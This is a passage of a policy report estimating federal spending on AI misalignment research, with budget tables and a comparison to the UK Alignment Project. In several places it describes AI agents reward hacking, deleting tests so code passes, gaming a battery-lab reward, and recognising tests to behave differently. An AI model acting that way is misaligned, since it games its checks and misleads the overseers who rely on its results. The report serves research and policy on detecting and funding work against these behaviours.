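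Two other projects are about attacks on scientific AI. The University of Arkansas leads one on AI models in power grids, with Brookhaven as a partner. At the University of Arizona, Marwan Krunz is developing tools to protect AI used in fusion, power grids and climate science, according to *Department of Energy selects 5 U of A research projects* (Rosenberg, 2026).

### Reward hacking underground

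The clearest mention of a misalignment problem is in MAESTRO, a Phase II geothermal energy project led by the University of California, Irvine. MAESTRO uses a language model to direct specialized AI agents that predict how rock will fracture, how water and heat will move through it, and whether pumping will cause earthquakes. The team plans to use data from 20 geothermal sites.

MAESTRO's abstract proposes a safeguard against reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, an agent rewarded for finding productive wells might exploit a flaw in a simulation and propose a well that yields more heat than the rock contains. A second model would grade each step of the agent's reasoning using conservation laws from physics, and would reject a step that creates energy from nothing even if the final plan scores well.

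This is a sensible use of physics, and few other fields have such reliable rules for catching a cheating agent. But the grader can reject only physically impossible plans, and a plan that produces more heat by raising the risk of earthquakes breaks no law of thermodynamics. MAESTRO has separate agents to estimate that risk, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

The 12 Phase II awards from October average $13.25 million. MAESTRO's safeguard is one part of one award, so the department is probably spending a small fraction of that amount on it.

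Argonne leads AI4HPC, a Phase II project on checking the changes AI agents make to scientific software. The department depends on simulation programs that scientists have developed over decades, and AI agents can now translate them or speed them up. Agents can also delete tests, as in the earlier example, so passing the tests is weak evidence that a program still works. Argonne's team wants to check the changes against a broader description of what correct science requires, and to record which model made each change. It will run every task with and without its software and compare completion rates, time, cost and the amount of human help.

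### Right answers and right goals

Most of these projects check whether an AI system's scientific answer is right. If a model predicts that a new alloy will melt at 1,400°C, for example, researchers can make the alloy and heat it. They can also use uncertainty quantification. The basic idea is to have the model predict a range, such as 1,350°C to 1,450°C, and check over many predictions whether the true value falls inside the range at the predicted rate.

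Sandia's Agent Bayes project applies similar discipline to theories. It is named after Bayes' rule, which in one form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If two theories start out equally likely and an experiment's result is four times as probable under the first, the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the first is right (assuming one of them is). An AI system that reasons this way should be less likely to announce a discovery on weak evidence.

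Checking an AI's goals differs from checking its answers, because every answer can be right while the goal is wrong. For example, the operators of a battery laboratory might want batteries that last for years in cars, but reward the agent running the laboratory for the longest lifetime it measures. The agent could learn to schedule its tests on cool nights, when batteries degrade more slowly. Its measurements would be accurate and reproducible under the same conditions, so checking the numbers would reveal no error.

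To find the problem, researchers would have to study the agent's choices. They could hold the temperature constant and see whether the agent looks for another shortcut, or tell it that a test will not count toward its score and see whether it schedules that test differently. They might also look for internal activity that tracks the reward rather than battery quality. AI Forge has a challenge on evaluating AI scientists, but it is also mainly about checking their results.

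Checking an AI agent's answers could also expose a bad goal, as when the agent fabricates data to earn a reward. Conservation laws, repeated experiments and records of each step make deception harder. These checks work best when people can state what a correct answer looks like, so the department's physicists are in a better position than someone supervising an AI system that gives policy advice.

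### What the laboratories study on their own

The national laboratories were working on AI security before the Genesis Mission. Oak Ridge opened its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in September 2023 to look for weaknesses in AI used for cybersecurity, biometrics, satellite imagery and nuclear nonproliferation. Its first partners were the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security's science office, which fits the usual arrangement of other agencies paying a laboratory for specific work. Much of the center's research is on attacks, such as fooling an image classifier or poisoning its training data.

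In a more precise study published in 2024, Livermore researchers trained image classifiers to resist small malicious changes to pictures and measured how robustness grew with model size and the amount and quality of training data. Their best model classified 74% of the attacked images correctly, about three percentage points more than the previous record. They predicted that even much larger models would level off near 90%. People also scored only about 90%, partly because some attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fit. The results suggest that bigger models alone won't solve adversarial robustness, though the study tested classifiers on small images, not language models.

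Pacific Northwest researchers did some basic work on interpretability in 2022, analyzing which changes to a neural network's internal numbers leave its output the same. In one common type of network, the artificial neurons can be reordered or rescaled without affecting the output, but not freely mixed. The researchers suggested that this may justify studying individual neurons to understand such a network. The laboratory paid for the work from its internal research fund. Each national laboratory may spend a few percent of its budget on projects it chooses itself, so these funds are one of the easier ways for a laboratory scientist to start alignment research without waiting for a federal program.

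In 2025, Argonne researchers proposed evaluating AI research assistants through a combination of multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, controlled experiments and observation of scientists who use AI in their daily work. Sandia's main strength is uncertainty quantification, for which it has developed software since the 1990s. One of its Genesis projects applies uncertainty quantification to an AI model of wind, combustion and aerosols.

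Starting in 2024, the NNSA and several laboratories tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge and helped design a filter that separates harmful questions from ordinary ones about nuclear energy or medicine. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter caught about 95% of harmful questions in a test with several hundred artificial prompts, with no false alarms. The work addresses misuse by people rather than alignment, but it shows that a laboratory can help test a commercial model without sharing weapons secrets with the company.

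It is unclear whether this work as a whole grew or shrank after Genesis began, because the department doesn't publish a separate total and much of the money comes from internal funds or other agencies. Research on protecting scientific AI from attack probably grew, because Genesis created a topic for it. Safety research seems to have become a lower priority. In 2024, under President Biden, the department proposed a large AI program called FASST with four main parts, one of them on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Congress never funded it on the planned scale. Among the 21 Genesis topics, the closest equivalents to that part are a cybersecurity topic and portions of two others.

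### What the laboratories could offer alignment research

The Energy Department laboratories' most obvious advantage is computing. Argonne's Aurora supercomputer has more than 60,000 graphics processors, and Oak Ridge and Livermore have comparable machines. A team could use a small part of one to train dozens of models with different concealed goals and test whether auditors can tell the models apart.

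A second advantage is that the laboratories can test models in classified settings. Los Alamos has run OpenAI models on a supercomputer inside its secure network. On such a network, researchers can give an agent realistic tasks involving secret material and watch whether it stays within its limits. They can also test abilities too dangerous to demonstrate in public.

The weapons laboratories also have decades of practice certifying systems they cannot fully test. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, yet laboratory directors must report each year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. Their scientists compare a margin *M*, the difference between a component's expected performance and the minimum required, with the uncertainty *U* in that estimate. If *M*/*U* is well above 1, they have reason for confidence. For example, a part expected to deliver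 120 units when 100 are required has a margin of 20, so with an uncertainty of 5 the ratio is 4.

An AI laboratory could adopt the practice of stating a required margin in advance and having a rival team challenge the evidence, as Livermore and Los Alamos do with each other's weapons. The calculation would be harder to transfer, because weapons scientists understand the physics well enough to estimate the uncertainty, *U*, but nobody has a comparable theory of how goals form in a neural network. Some AI agents can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which a warhead cannot do.

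Researchers also face considerable practical limits. The department expects demand for its computers to exceed supply and allocates computing time only after making awards, so a team may win funding before it knows whether it can run its experiments. At nine months, the projects are even shorter than those in AI Forge. Foreign citizens, who make up much of the alignment field, often cannot work on classified projects, and laboratory staff cannot take part in AI Forge.

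Genesis also depends on companies whose models the laboratories might need to criticize, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scientists will become used to these companies' tools. A laboratory could still publish an unfavorable evaluation, and its federal funding makes it more independent than a contractor paid by the company. But Genesis has no separate budget for such evaluations, so the laboratory would have to find the money and computing time elsewhere.

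## How much federal money reached misalignment research

The US government probably committed between $1 million and $13 million a year to research on misaligned goals, deception and loss of control in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Including interpretability and the oversight of general-purpose models raises the range to between $3 million and $37 million. Adding robustness and assurance raises it to between $30 million and $183 million. No agency publishes a figure for any of these subjects, so the ranges are sums of the programs described in earlier sections, and some of the inputs are little better than guesses. They exclude classified research.

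### Why no official figure exists

The closest thing to an official count of this spending is the National Science and Technology Council's yearly supplement to the president's budget, which covers federal research on information technology. The council sorts this research into 12 categories, including AI. Under AI, it mentions "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" once, in a sentence that also covers defenses against AI-driven cyberattacks, and gives no dollar amount for any of them.

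The categories also overlap. NITRD, the program that coordinates the reporting, notes that agencies list some AI work elsewhere, such as research on robots under robotics and some research on data analysis under data management. A project to stop robots from exploiting flaws in their reward signals might therefore not appear under AI. The council publishes a separate table of AI research in the other categories, which totals $1,833.9 million for 2025, on top of $2,357.4 million in the AI category.

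More than half of the extra money, $975.7 million, comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which seems to have calculated it with a formula. In 2024, 2025 and the request for 2026, NIH counted 40.3% of its research on large datasets and 37.7% of its research on human-computer interaction as AI. An agency that added up individual projects would be unlikely to get the same percentages every year. DARPA has no entry in the separate table, although the council estimates that it spent $261.9 million on cybersecurity research in 2025, and some of that could well involve AI.

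Official figures for the same agency can also disagree. For 2025, the council's two tables give NSF $890.1 million for AI, while NSF's own plan was $965.2 million. For 2024, the council's figure was higher, at $824.9 million against $635.7 million in NSF's plan. The 2025 figures differ by about $75 million, and misalignment research may receive less than a tenth of that, so the government cannot reliably report how much that research receives.

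The figures are also published late. The council released its supplement on the 2026 request in May 2026, a year after the request and more than seven months into the fiscal year. The supplement did not include the amounts Congress had provided. SCSP, a think tank focused on technological competition with China, says federal AI research is difficult to track because of a lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting, and that temporary funding laws make the problem worse (SCSP, 2024).

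### What other public records can show

The government also counts research by scientific field. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D* lists $95.2 billion in research obligations for fiscal year 2025, including $5.09 billion for computer and information sciences. It is useful for checking agencies' totals, but it has no column for AI, and a biologist's grant to build a protein model may count as life sciences.

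The public database of federal spending lists contracts and grants with the recipient, the amount committed and a short description. It is the best place to check whether an announced award became a binding commitment, but it is much less useful for finding out what the research was about, because the description may be only a program's name.

A search of contract descriptions also picks up a lot that isn't research. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 contracts that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for almost 99% of the potential value. This total would include a contract for invoice-sorting software if its description mentioned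 AI, but it leaves out NSF's grants because they aren't contracts. The potential value is nearly 13 times the amount obligated and includes work that agencies may never order.

Agencies' own award searches provide more detail, and NSF's includes abstracts. But as the earlier test with 12 NSF projects showed, search terms for alignment either miss relevant grants or return many irrelevant ones. Researchers also use grants for work that nobody foresaw when the agency approved the funding.

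*SoSBench* (2025), a test of language models' safety alignment in six scientific fields, acknowledges support from NSF, the Navy, the Air Force, NASA and DARPA. Two of the NSF grants have numbers beginning with 19 and 20, which indicate proposals from about 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so their abstracts are unlikely to mention language model alignment. The DARPA money came from TIAMAT, a program about transferring robots' skills from simulation to the real world. Federal money helped pay for this safety research, but an award search for "alignment" would probably not find these grants, and the acknowledgments do not show how much each one contributed.

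### Three scopes

The estimate uses three definitions of the research, each of which includes the one before.

The narrow scope covers research on misaligned goals, deception and loss of control. It includes the hypothetical university project that trains a model to pursue a concealed goal, CAISI's study of agents that cheat on tests, and work on containing an agent that may not be trustworthy.

The middle scope adds interpretability and the oversight of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. NSF's Deep Inference Fabric is the clearest example. Its users can look for concealed goals in a model, but they can also study how the model stores geographic facts.

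The broad scope adds adversarial robustness and AI assurance for any kind of AI system. DARPA's SABER program, in which a red team attacks the AI in military vehicles, counts only in this scope. All three scopes exclude research on using AI for science. They also exclude tests of whether AI can help people make weapons, unless those tests also examine a model's safeguards.

Projects are sorted by their research question, not by the agency's reason for funding them. A DARPA project on concealed goals would be in the narrow scope even if DARPA funded it to get AI into military use faster.

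### The method, with CAISI as an example

For each program, the estimate multiplies three numbers. It then adds up the results and removes money counted twice:

total = Σ (*B* × *o* × *s*) − *D*

*B* is the program's budget for the fiscal year. *o* is the share of that budget the agency obligated that year, which can exceed 100% if money was left over from the year before. *s* is the share of the obligated money that went to research within the chosen scope. *D* is money that appears under more than one program or agency.

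The National AI Research Institutes show why *D* is needed. NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes* reports $118.5 million in federal money for them in 2023, but only $64.4 million of that came from NSF, which leads the program. Treating the whole sum as NSF's and then adding the other agencies' AI budgets would count $54.1 million twice.

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 (*B*). NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI that year, 125% of the $56.0 million appropriated, by using leftover money. If CAISI obligated money at the same rate (*o* = 1.25), it obligated $12.5 million.

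CAISI's publications are the only public evidence for *s*. Three of the 16 are about misaligned behavior, so *s* is 19% in the narrow scope and the result is $2.4 million. The middle scope also includes the guidance on monitoring models after release, so *s* is four of 16, or 25%, and the result is $3.1 million.

The broad scope also includes the other five publications on measurement and the post about hijacked agents, which raises the share to ten of 16, or 63%, and the result to $7.8 million. The six evaluations of Chinese models are harder to classify, because most of them test safeguards as well as hacking skills. If they count in full, the share rises to 100% and the result to the whole $12.5 million.

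The cheating study probably cost little, so the low estimates assume that only 5% of CAISI's money went to the narrow scope and 10% to the middle one. Nothing needs to be subtracted within CAISI, but its $12.5 million must be subtracted from the total for NIST's AI work.

### The inputs

The table gives the amount obligated (*B* × *o*) in millions of dollars and the assumed shares within each scope. Where there are two numbers, they are the low and high values.

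| Program | FY2025 | FY2026 | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 7.5 | 12.5 | 5–19% | 10–25% | 60–100% |
| NIST's other AI work | 30.7 | 57.5 | 0–1% | 0–5% | 20–60% |
| AI Forge | – | 0 | – | – | – |
| Other defense and intelligence programs | 1.8–50 | 8.6–50 | 0–5% | 0–20% | 100% |
| NSF: Deep Inference Fabric | 2.3–4.6 | 0–2.8 | 0–20% | 100% | 100% |
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
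| NSF's other AI grants | 888–961 | 655–962 | 0.1–0.6% | 0.3–1.5% | 1.7–5% |
| Energy Department, trustworthy and secure AI | 0–10 | 7.5–35 | 0–2% | 0–10% | 100% |

The 2025 figure for CAISI is based on the $10 million maximum reported in the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), and on the assumption that CAISI, like the rest of NIST's AI work, committed 75% of its money that year. The maximum was for "FY24/25," so if it covered two years, the true figure is lower. The row for NIST's other AI work is the rest of what NIST obligated or planned to obligate for AI. Its shares are guesses based on how much general measurement and standards work NIST does.

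AI Forge did not exist in 2025. It is counted as zero for 2026 because no awards are public, although DARPA may have committed money to the program's administrator.

The low values for the other defense and intelligence programs include only the AI Quantified and SABER contracts that appear in public notices, counted as if their full value had been obligated. The high values are based on a guess of five active programs at $10 million a year each, though SABER's two known contracts total $8.6 million. The narrow share is small because none of the programs is mainly about wrong goals. The 20% share in the middle scope would fit if one of the five programs, such as IARPA's work on faults in language models, were about general-purpose models.

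NSF committed $4.6 million to the Deep Inference Fabric between the initial award in 2024 and August 2025. Some of this may have come before fiscal year 2025 began, so the low estimate includes only half of it. NSF had yet to commit another $2.8 million, and may have provided all or none of it in 2026. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program probably made its last new grants before October 2024. Its researchers are still spending that money, but NSF obligated it in earlier years, except for any it committed in later installments.

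For NSF's other grants in 2025, the low amount is the council's total and the high amount is NSF's own. For 2026, the low amount is the president's request and the high amount assumes that AI funding stayed at the 2025 level. The table subtracts the Deep Inference Fabric from each of these amounts. The shares are based on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program whose first round of grants equaled 1.7% of NSF's planned AI funding for 2024. The two projects closest to alignment equaled about 0.3%. The narrow range runs from a third of that figure, because the program has closed, to twice that figure, because interest in the subject has grown.

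The Energy Department's low estimate for 2026 is based on 15 small Genesis projects on trustworthy or secure AI, at $500,000 each. The high estimate is based on about 33 projects at $750,000 each, plus $10 million for the laboratories' own security research. Some projects selected in July may not have received money by the end of September. The estimate excludes the Genesis awards of December 2025. It also excludes the larger awards of October 2026, including the geothermal project with a safeguard against reward hacking, because they belong to fiscal year 2027. The 2% narrow share is roughly equivalent to one $750,000 project, the trust layer for particle accelerators.

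### The estimate for 2025 and 2026

Multiplying the amounts by the shares gives these results, in millions of dollars. The totals use unrounded figures, so they may differ slightly from the sum of the rows.

| Program | Narrow, 2025 | Narrow, 2026 | Middle, 2025 | Middle, 2026 | Broad, 2025 | Broad, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 0.4–1.4 | 0.6–2.4 | 0.8–1.9 | 1.3–3.1 | 4.5–7.5 | 7.5–12.5 |
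| NIST's other AI work | 0–0.3 | 0–0.6 | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 6.1–18.4 | 11.5–34.5 |
| AI Forge | – | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Other defense and intelligence programs | 0–2.5 | 0–2.5 | 0–10.0 | 0–10.0 | 1.8–50.0 | 8.6–50.0 |
| NSF: Deep Inference Fabric | 0–0.9 | 0–0.6 | 2.3–4.6 | 0–2.8 | 2.3–4.6 | 0–2.8 |
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NSF's other AI grants | 0.9–5.8 | 0.7–5.8 | 2.7–14.4 | 2.0–14.4 | 15.1–48.1 | 11.1–48.1 |
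| Energy Department | 0–0.2 | 0–0.7 | 0–1.0 | 0–3.5 | 0–10.0 | 7.5–35.0 |
| Total | 1.3–11.1 | 1.3–12.5 | 5.7–33.4 | 3.2–36.7 | 29.8–138.6 | 46.2–182.9 |

The true figures are unlikely to be at either end of the range, because that would require nearly every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric mean of the two ends is a reasonable central guess when a range is this wide. For 2026, that is about $4 million in the narrow scope, $11 million in the middle scope and $92 million in the broad scope.

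These numbers can't show whether spending on misalignment rose between 2025 and 2026, because the uncertainty is far larger than the change. The increase in the broad scope is more likely to be real, but it comes mostly from the Genesis Mission and money NIST carried over.

AI Forge is a modest program, but it could account for a large part of all federal spending on misalignment in 2027. If DARPA supports six projects at $1.5 million each, spread evenly across the challenges, it would spend $9 million. In the first cycle, three of the 15 challenges are directly about alignment, so $1.8 million would be in the narrow scope. GovSignals lists nine challenges for the second cycle. If the three on AI control all count as narrow, that scope would get $3 million. Adding the two on interpretability and the one on checking results that exceed human expertise would bring the middle scope to $6 million.

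### Which assumptions matter most

The choice of scope has by far the largest effect on the estimate. Going from the narrow scope to the broad one multiplies the high estimate for 2026 by about 15 and the low estimate by about 36. Two people who agree on every budget figure could therefore put federal spending at $5 million or $100 million, depending on the scope they use.

Within a scope, the effects are smaller. The table shows by how many millions of dollars the high estimate for 2026 falls if one assumption changes to its low value.

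| Assumption changed to its low value | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of NSF's other AI grants in scope | 4.8 | 11.5 | 31.8 |
| Size of the other defense and intelligence programs | 2.1 | 8.3 | 41.4 |
| Share of those programs in scope | 2.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| NSF's total AI funding | 1.8 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| Share of CAISI's work in scope | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Share of NIST's other AI work in scope | 0.6 | 2.9 | 23.0 |
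| Size of the Energy Department's work | 0.6 | 2.8 | 27.5 |

For research on misalignment in the strict sense, the most important unknown is how many ordinary NSF grants support it. Half a percent of NSF's AI funding is nearly $5 million, about twice the high estimate for CAISI. Reading a random sample of a few hundred NSF abstracts could narrow the range considerably. In the broad scope, the size of the defense programs matters more, and outsiders have no similar way to narrow that uncertainty.

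The ranges don't cover every possible error. If all of CAISI's work, published and unpublished, were about misalignment, the high narrow estimate for 2026 would rise by $10.1 million, to $22.6 million. That is very unlikely, but public records cannot rule it out.

The estimate also omits agencies that earlier sections did not cover, such as the Navy and Air Force research offices credited in *SoSBench*. Defense Department organizations other than DARPA reported about $531 million in AI research for 2025. If the same narrow shares applied there as at NSF, these organizations would add $0.5 million to $3.2 million to the estimate. Classified programs could add an unknown amount. The government's own IT research totals also exclude them, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

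### Where earlier estimates came from

People who argue for more spending often claim that the United States spends less than $0.1 billion a year on AI safety. An early version appears in *A better statement on AI risk*, a proposal for an open letter by "one or two anonymous guys", which compares the sum with military spending of $800 billion. It cites a news article that gave the AI Safety Institute's budget as $10 million and an estimate that worldwide funding for AI safety was between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion, neither of which is a count of federal spending. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a later proposal, cites the same two sources.

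McAleese and Sempere (2023) made the worldwide estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. They mainly added up grants by private foundations and estimated spending by companies and universities. For the US government, they counted NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program at $10 million a year, which includes Open Philanthropy's share. They did not include DARPA, the Energy Department or NIST.

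McAleese and Sempere also estimated other academic research on AI safety at about $1 million a year, but their model's range was $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded AI safety, and the high end includes other academics' contributions. Like the federal estimate, this one depends heavily on what is counted.

The claim of less than $0.1 billion has weak sources but is probably right for the narrow and middle scopes, where even the high estimates for 2026 are $13 million and $37 million. It could easily be wrong for the broad scope, where the central guess for 2026 is about $92 million and the range extends well above $100 million, so anyone who repeats the claim should state what it covers. Saying the government spends "nearly" $0.1 billion on alignment would also be misleading, because the original claim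 was only an upper limit.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an economic argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a much higher figure for US spending on AI safety, roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but cites no source. If this were all federal research funding, it would be a quarter to almost half of all federal AI research funding in 2025, which is not plausible. The figure may include spending by AI companies, or software security and other work outside even the broad scope.

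Other figures are accurate for one part of the government but are often cited as the total for all of it. The Center for AI Policy's $10 million figure was the maximum for the AI Safety Institute and did not include NSF or DARPA. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing tools, makes the opposite mistake by attributing all $55 million of NIST's AI money to CAISI.

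### The share of federal AI research

The council's supplement gives these totals for unclassified federal AI research, in millions of dollars:

| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimate | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI category | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI research in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The request for 2026 was a third less than the 2025 estimate, but Congress rejected many of the cuts it reflected, and the council notes that actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests. A total based on the final 2026 appropriations does not seem to be public. In 2024, SCSP put federal AI research spending at roughly $3 billion a year and contrasted it with the $32 billion that the National Security Commission on AI had recommended in 2021. SCSP's figure probably differs from the council's later total for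 2024 mostly because the two include different amounts of AI research from other categories.

Based on the 2025 total, misalignment research received 0.03% to 0.27% of federal AI research money under the narrow scope, 0.14% to 0.8% under the middle scope, and 0.7% to 3.3% under the broad scope. The percentages are approximate because the council's estimate is based on appropriations and the program figures are mostly obligations. The council's total also overstates funding for research on AI itself because it includes a great deal of science that uses AI as a tool. NIH alone accounts for $1.26 billion of the total, more than 100 times the high estimate for the narrow scope.

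## Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that has awarded about £27 million ($36 million) to some 60 research projects. The US government has no comparable program with public awards. The two governments may spend similar amounts on research on misalignment, interpretability and the oversight of general-purpose models, because several US agencies fund such work. The UK spends much more relative to the size of its economy.

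### How the fund works

The fund opened on July 30, 2025 with just over £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar research in its AI Action Plan, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners, including Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two British public research funders, UKRI and ARIA. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three other organizations joined, and the total rose to £27 million.

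The fund's subject is much narrower than AI Forge's, since most of AI Forge's challenges are not directly about alignment. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". It covers how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, which is AI control, and how to build systems that do not try. The university team that studies concealed goals could apply to the fund without presenting its work as protection against an enemy.

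Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing resources, including up to £5 million in AWS credits shared across the fund, and an expert at the institute advises each project. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects should generally last six to 24 months, and a university may submit any number of different proposals. Applicants can be of any nationality. AI Forge has stricter rules on project length, the number of proposals per university, and nationality.

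The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their proposals, and chose 60 after outside experts reviewed them. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded. The institute announced the winners in February 2026, less than seven months after the project's launch, whereas DARPA took more than ten months from the Action Plan's release just to announce AI Forge.

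The institute has not kept up that pace. In February, the UK government promised a second round for the summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the AI Security Institute had written on its *The Alignment Project* page, without giving a reason, that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

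### What the grants pay for

The average award is about £450,000, or $600,000. One of the larger ones probably went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where it will support five full-time researchers for two years. If the grant is £1 million, it provides £100,000 per researcher per year, including overheads. The institute says the researchers will study whether AI models can detect that they are being tested. DARPA included the same problem in AI Forge's challenge on predictive evaluation.

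At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the training task, and researchers cannot easily predict which one will result. For instance, a programming agent might learn to write working code or pursue the simpler goal of passing tests. The Stanford team uses an optimizer whose results should follow a known probability distribution. It will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training toward an aligned solution when a misaligned one is simpler.

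Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI alignment. One of their subjects is "memory design," which is possible because developers can make an AI system forget things. For example, an operator might erase an agent's memory of past inspections so it cannot learn how often they happen. Economists have studied inspections of companies and people for decades, but they could not assume that an inspector controls what those being inspected remember.

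The institute also funded LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the team trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with its own goals. Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward, but how it handled this one is unclear.

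At least four of the 60 projects have leaders at US universities. Besides the two above, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's work on a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi's project on the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Three of the four are at Stanford, which was not on AI Forge's list of participating institutions in August 2026. If all four received average grants, together they got about $2.4 million, more than half of the central estimate for US government commitments to narrowly defined misalignment research in fiscal year 2026.

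### How much of it is government money

The £27 million combines public, corporate and philanthropic money, and the institute has not published a full breakdown. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The UK government attributed the rest of the £12 million increase to Microsoft and others. The government's share is therefore probably no more than the original £15 million, some of which came from the first nine partners.

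The AI Security Institute describes its work as including more than £15 million in grants, which may be the Alignment Project's original sum or the total for everything the institute funds. If it is the total, it also covers two other grant programs. The Challenge Fund for research on AI security is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Another program gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for protecting infrastructure and institutions from AI risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Subtracting both gives a lower estimate of about £6 million for alignment.

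The comparison below uses £6 million to £15 million for the UK's public contribution. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits or the venture capital that partners may offer to companies.

Partners could also influence which research gets done. OpenAI says its money does not affect selection and only lets the fund support more proposals that have already passed review. But the institute told applicants that certain funders might use their own scoring methods. In AI Forge, companies helped choose the problems instead.

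### The institute's budget and staff

The Associated Press's one-eighth ratio, in the story carried by ABC News, implies a UK budget of about $80 million, or £60 million.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of £360 million in government backing but no period. The institute dates from 2023, and the government's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets through March 2029. If the total covers those six fiscal years, it comes to £60 million a year:

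£360 million ÷ 6 × $1.34 = $80 million

This matches the Associated Press's ratio. If the £360 million covered only the first three years, the annual budget would be $161 million and CAISI's would be one-sixteenth of it. The longer period is more likely, because £120 million a year would be an exceptionally generous budget for an institute with roughly 100 employees. The Times reports that staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000. Even if all 100 earned that much, salaries would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of £60 million. The rest would have to pay for pensions, computing, contractors and grants.

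The ratio may soon change. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, again without saying over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, this would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million ($134 million) a year. That would be 13 times CAISI's current budget and five times the $27 million the White House has requested for 2027.

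Little of the other money in that budget is for alignment research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for cyber defense. The item closest to alignment is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Its work is mostly operational, although it may have to develop new monitoring methods.

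### Comparing like with like

Conversions here use $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's figures and by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million.

The UK fund made awards in US fiscal year 2026 but none in 2025. Over the two years, the whole fund averages £13.5 million ($18 million) a year. The UK government's share of £6 million to £15 million averages £3 million to £7.5 million ($4 million to $10 million) a year. No US federal program devoted to alignment is known to have made new awards in either year.

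The UK institute does its own alignment research as well as funding grants. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces a minister's answer from March 2026, the institute's researchers study whether AI could evade human control and how readily models take misaligned actions. They also study hacking, weapons and the manipulation of people. If 15% to 40% of the £60 million budget belongs in the middle scope, which covers misalignment, interpretability and the oversight of general-purpose models, the amount is £9 million to £24 million ($12 million to $32 million), including the grants. The percentages are guesses, and the low one assumes £3 million in grants and £6 million in staff research.

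The US range for the same scope in 2026 is $3 million to $37 million. The central guess is about $20 million for the UK and about $11 million for the US, but the two ranges overlap too much to tell which government spends more.

The US economy is roughly $31 trillion a year, and the UK's is roughly $4 trillion. The last column multiplies each UK amount by 7.75, the ratio of the two, to show what the United States would have to spend to match it as a share of GDP.

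| Annual spending | UK | US | US amount needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | $80 million | $10 million | $620 million |
| Alignment grants, all funders | $18 million | None public | $140 million |
| Alignment grants, UK public money | $4–10 million | None public | $31–78 million |
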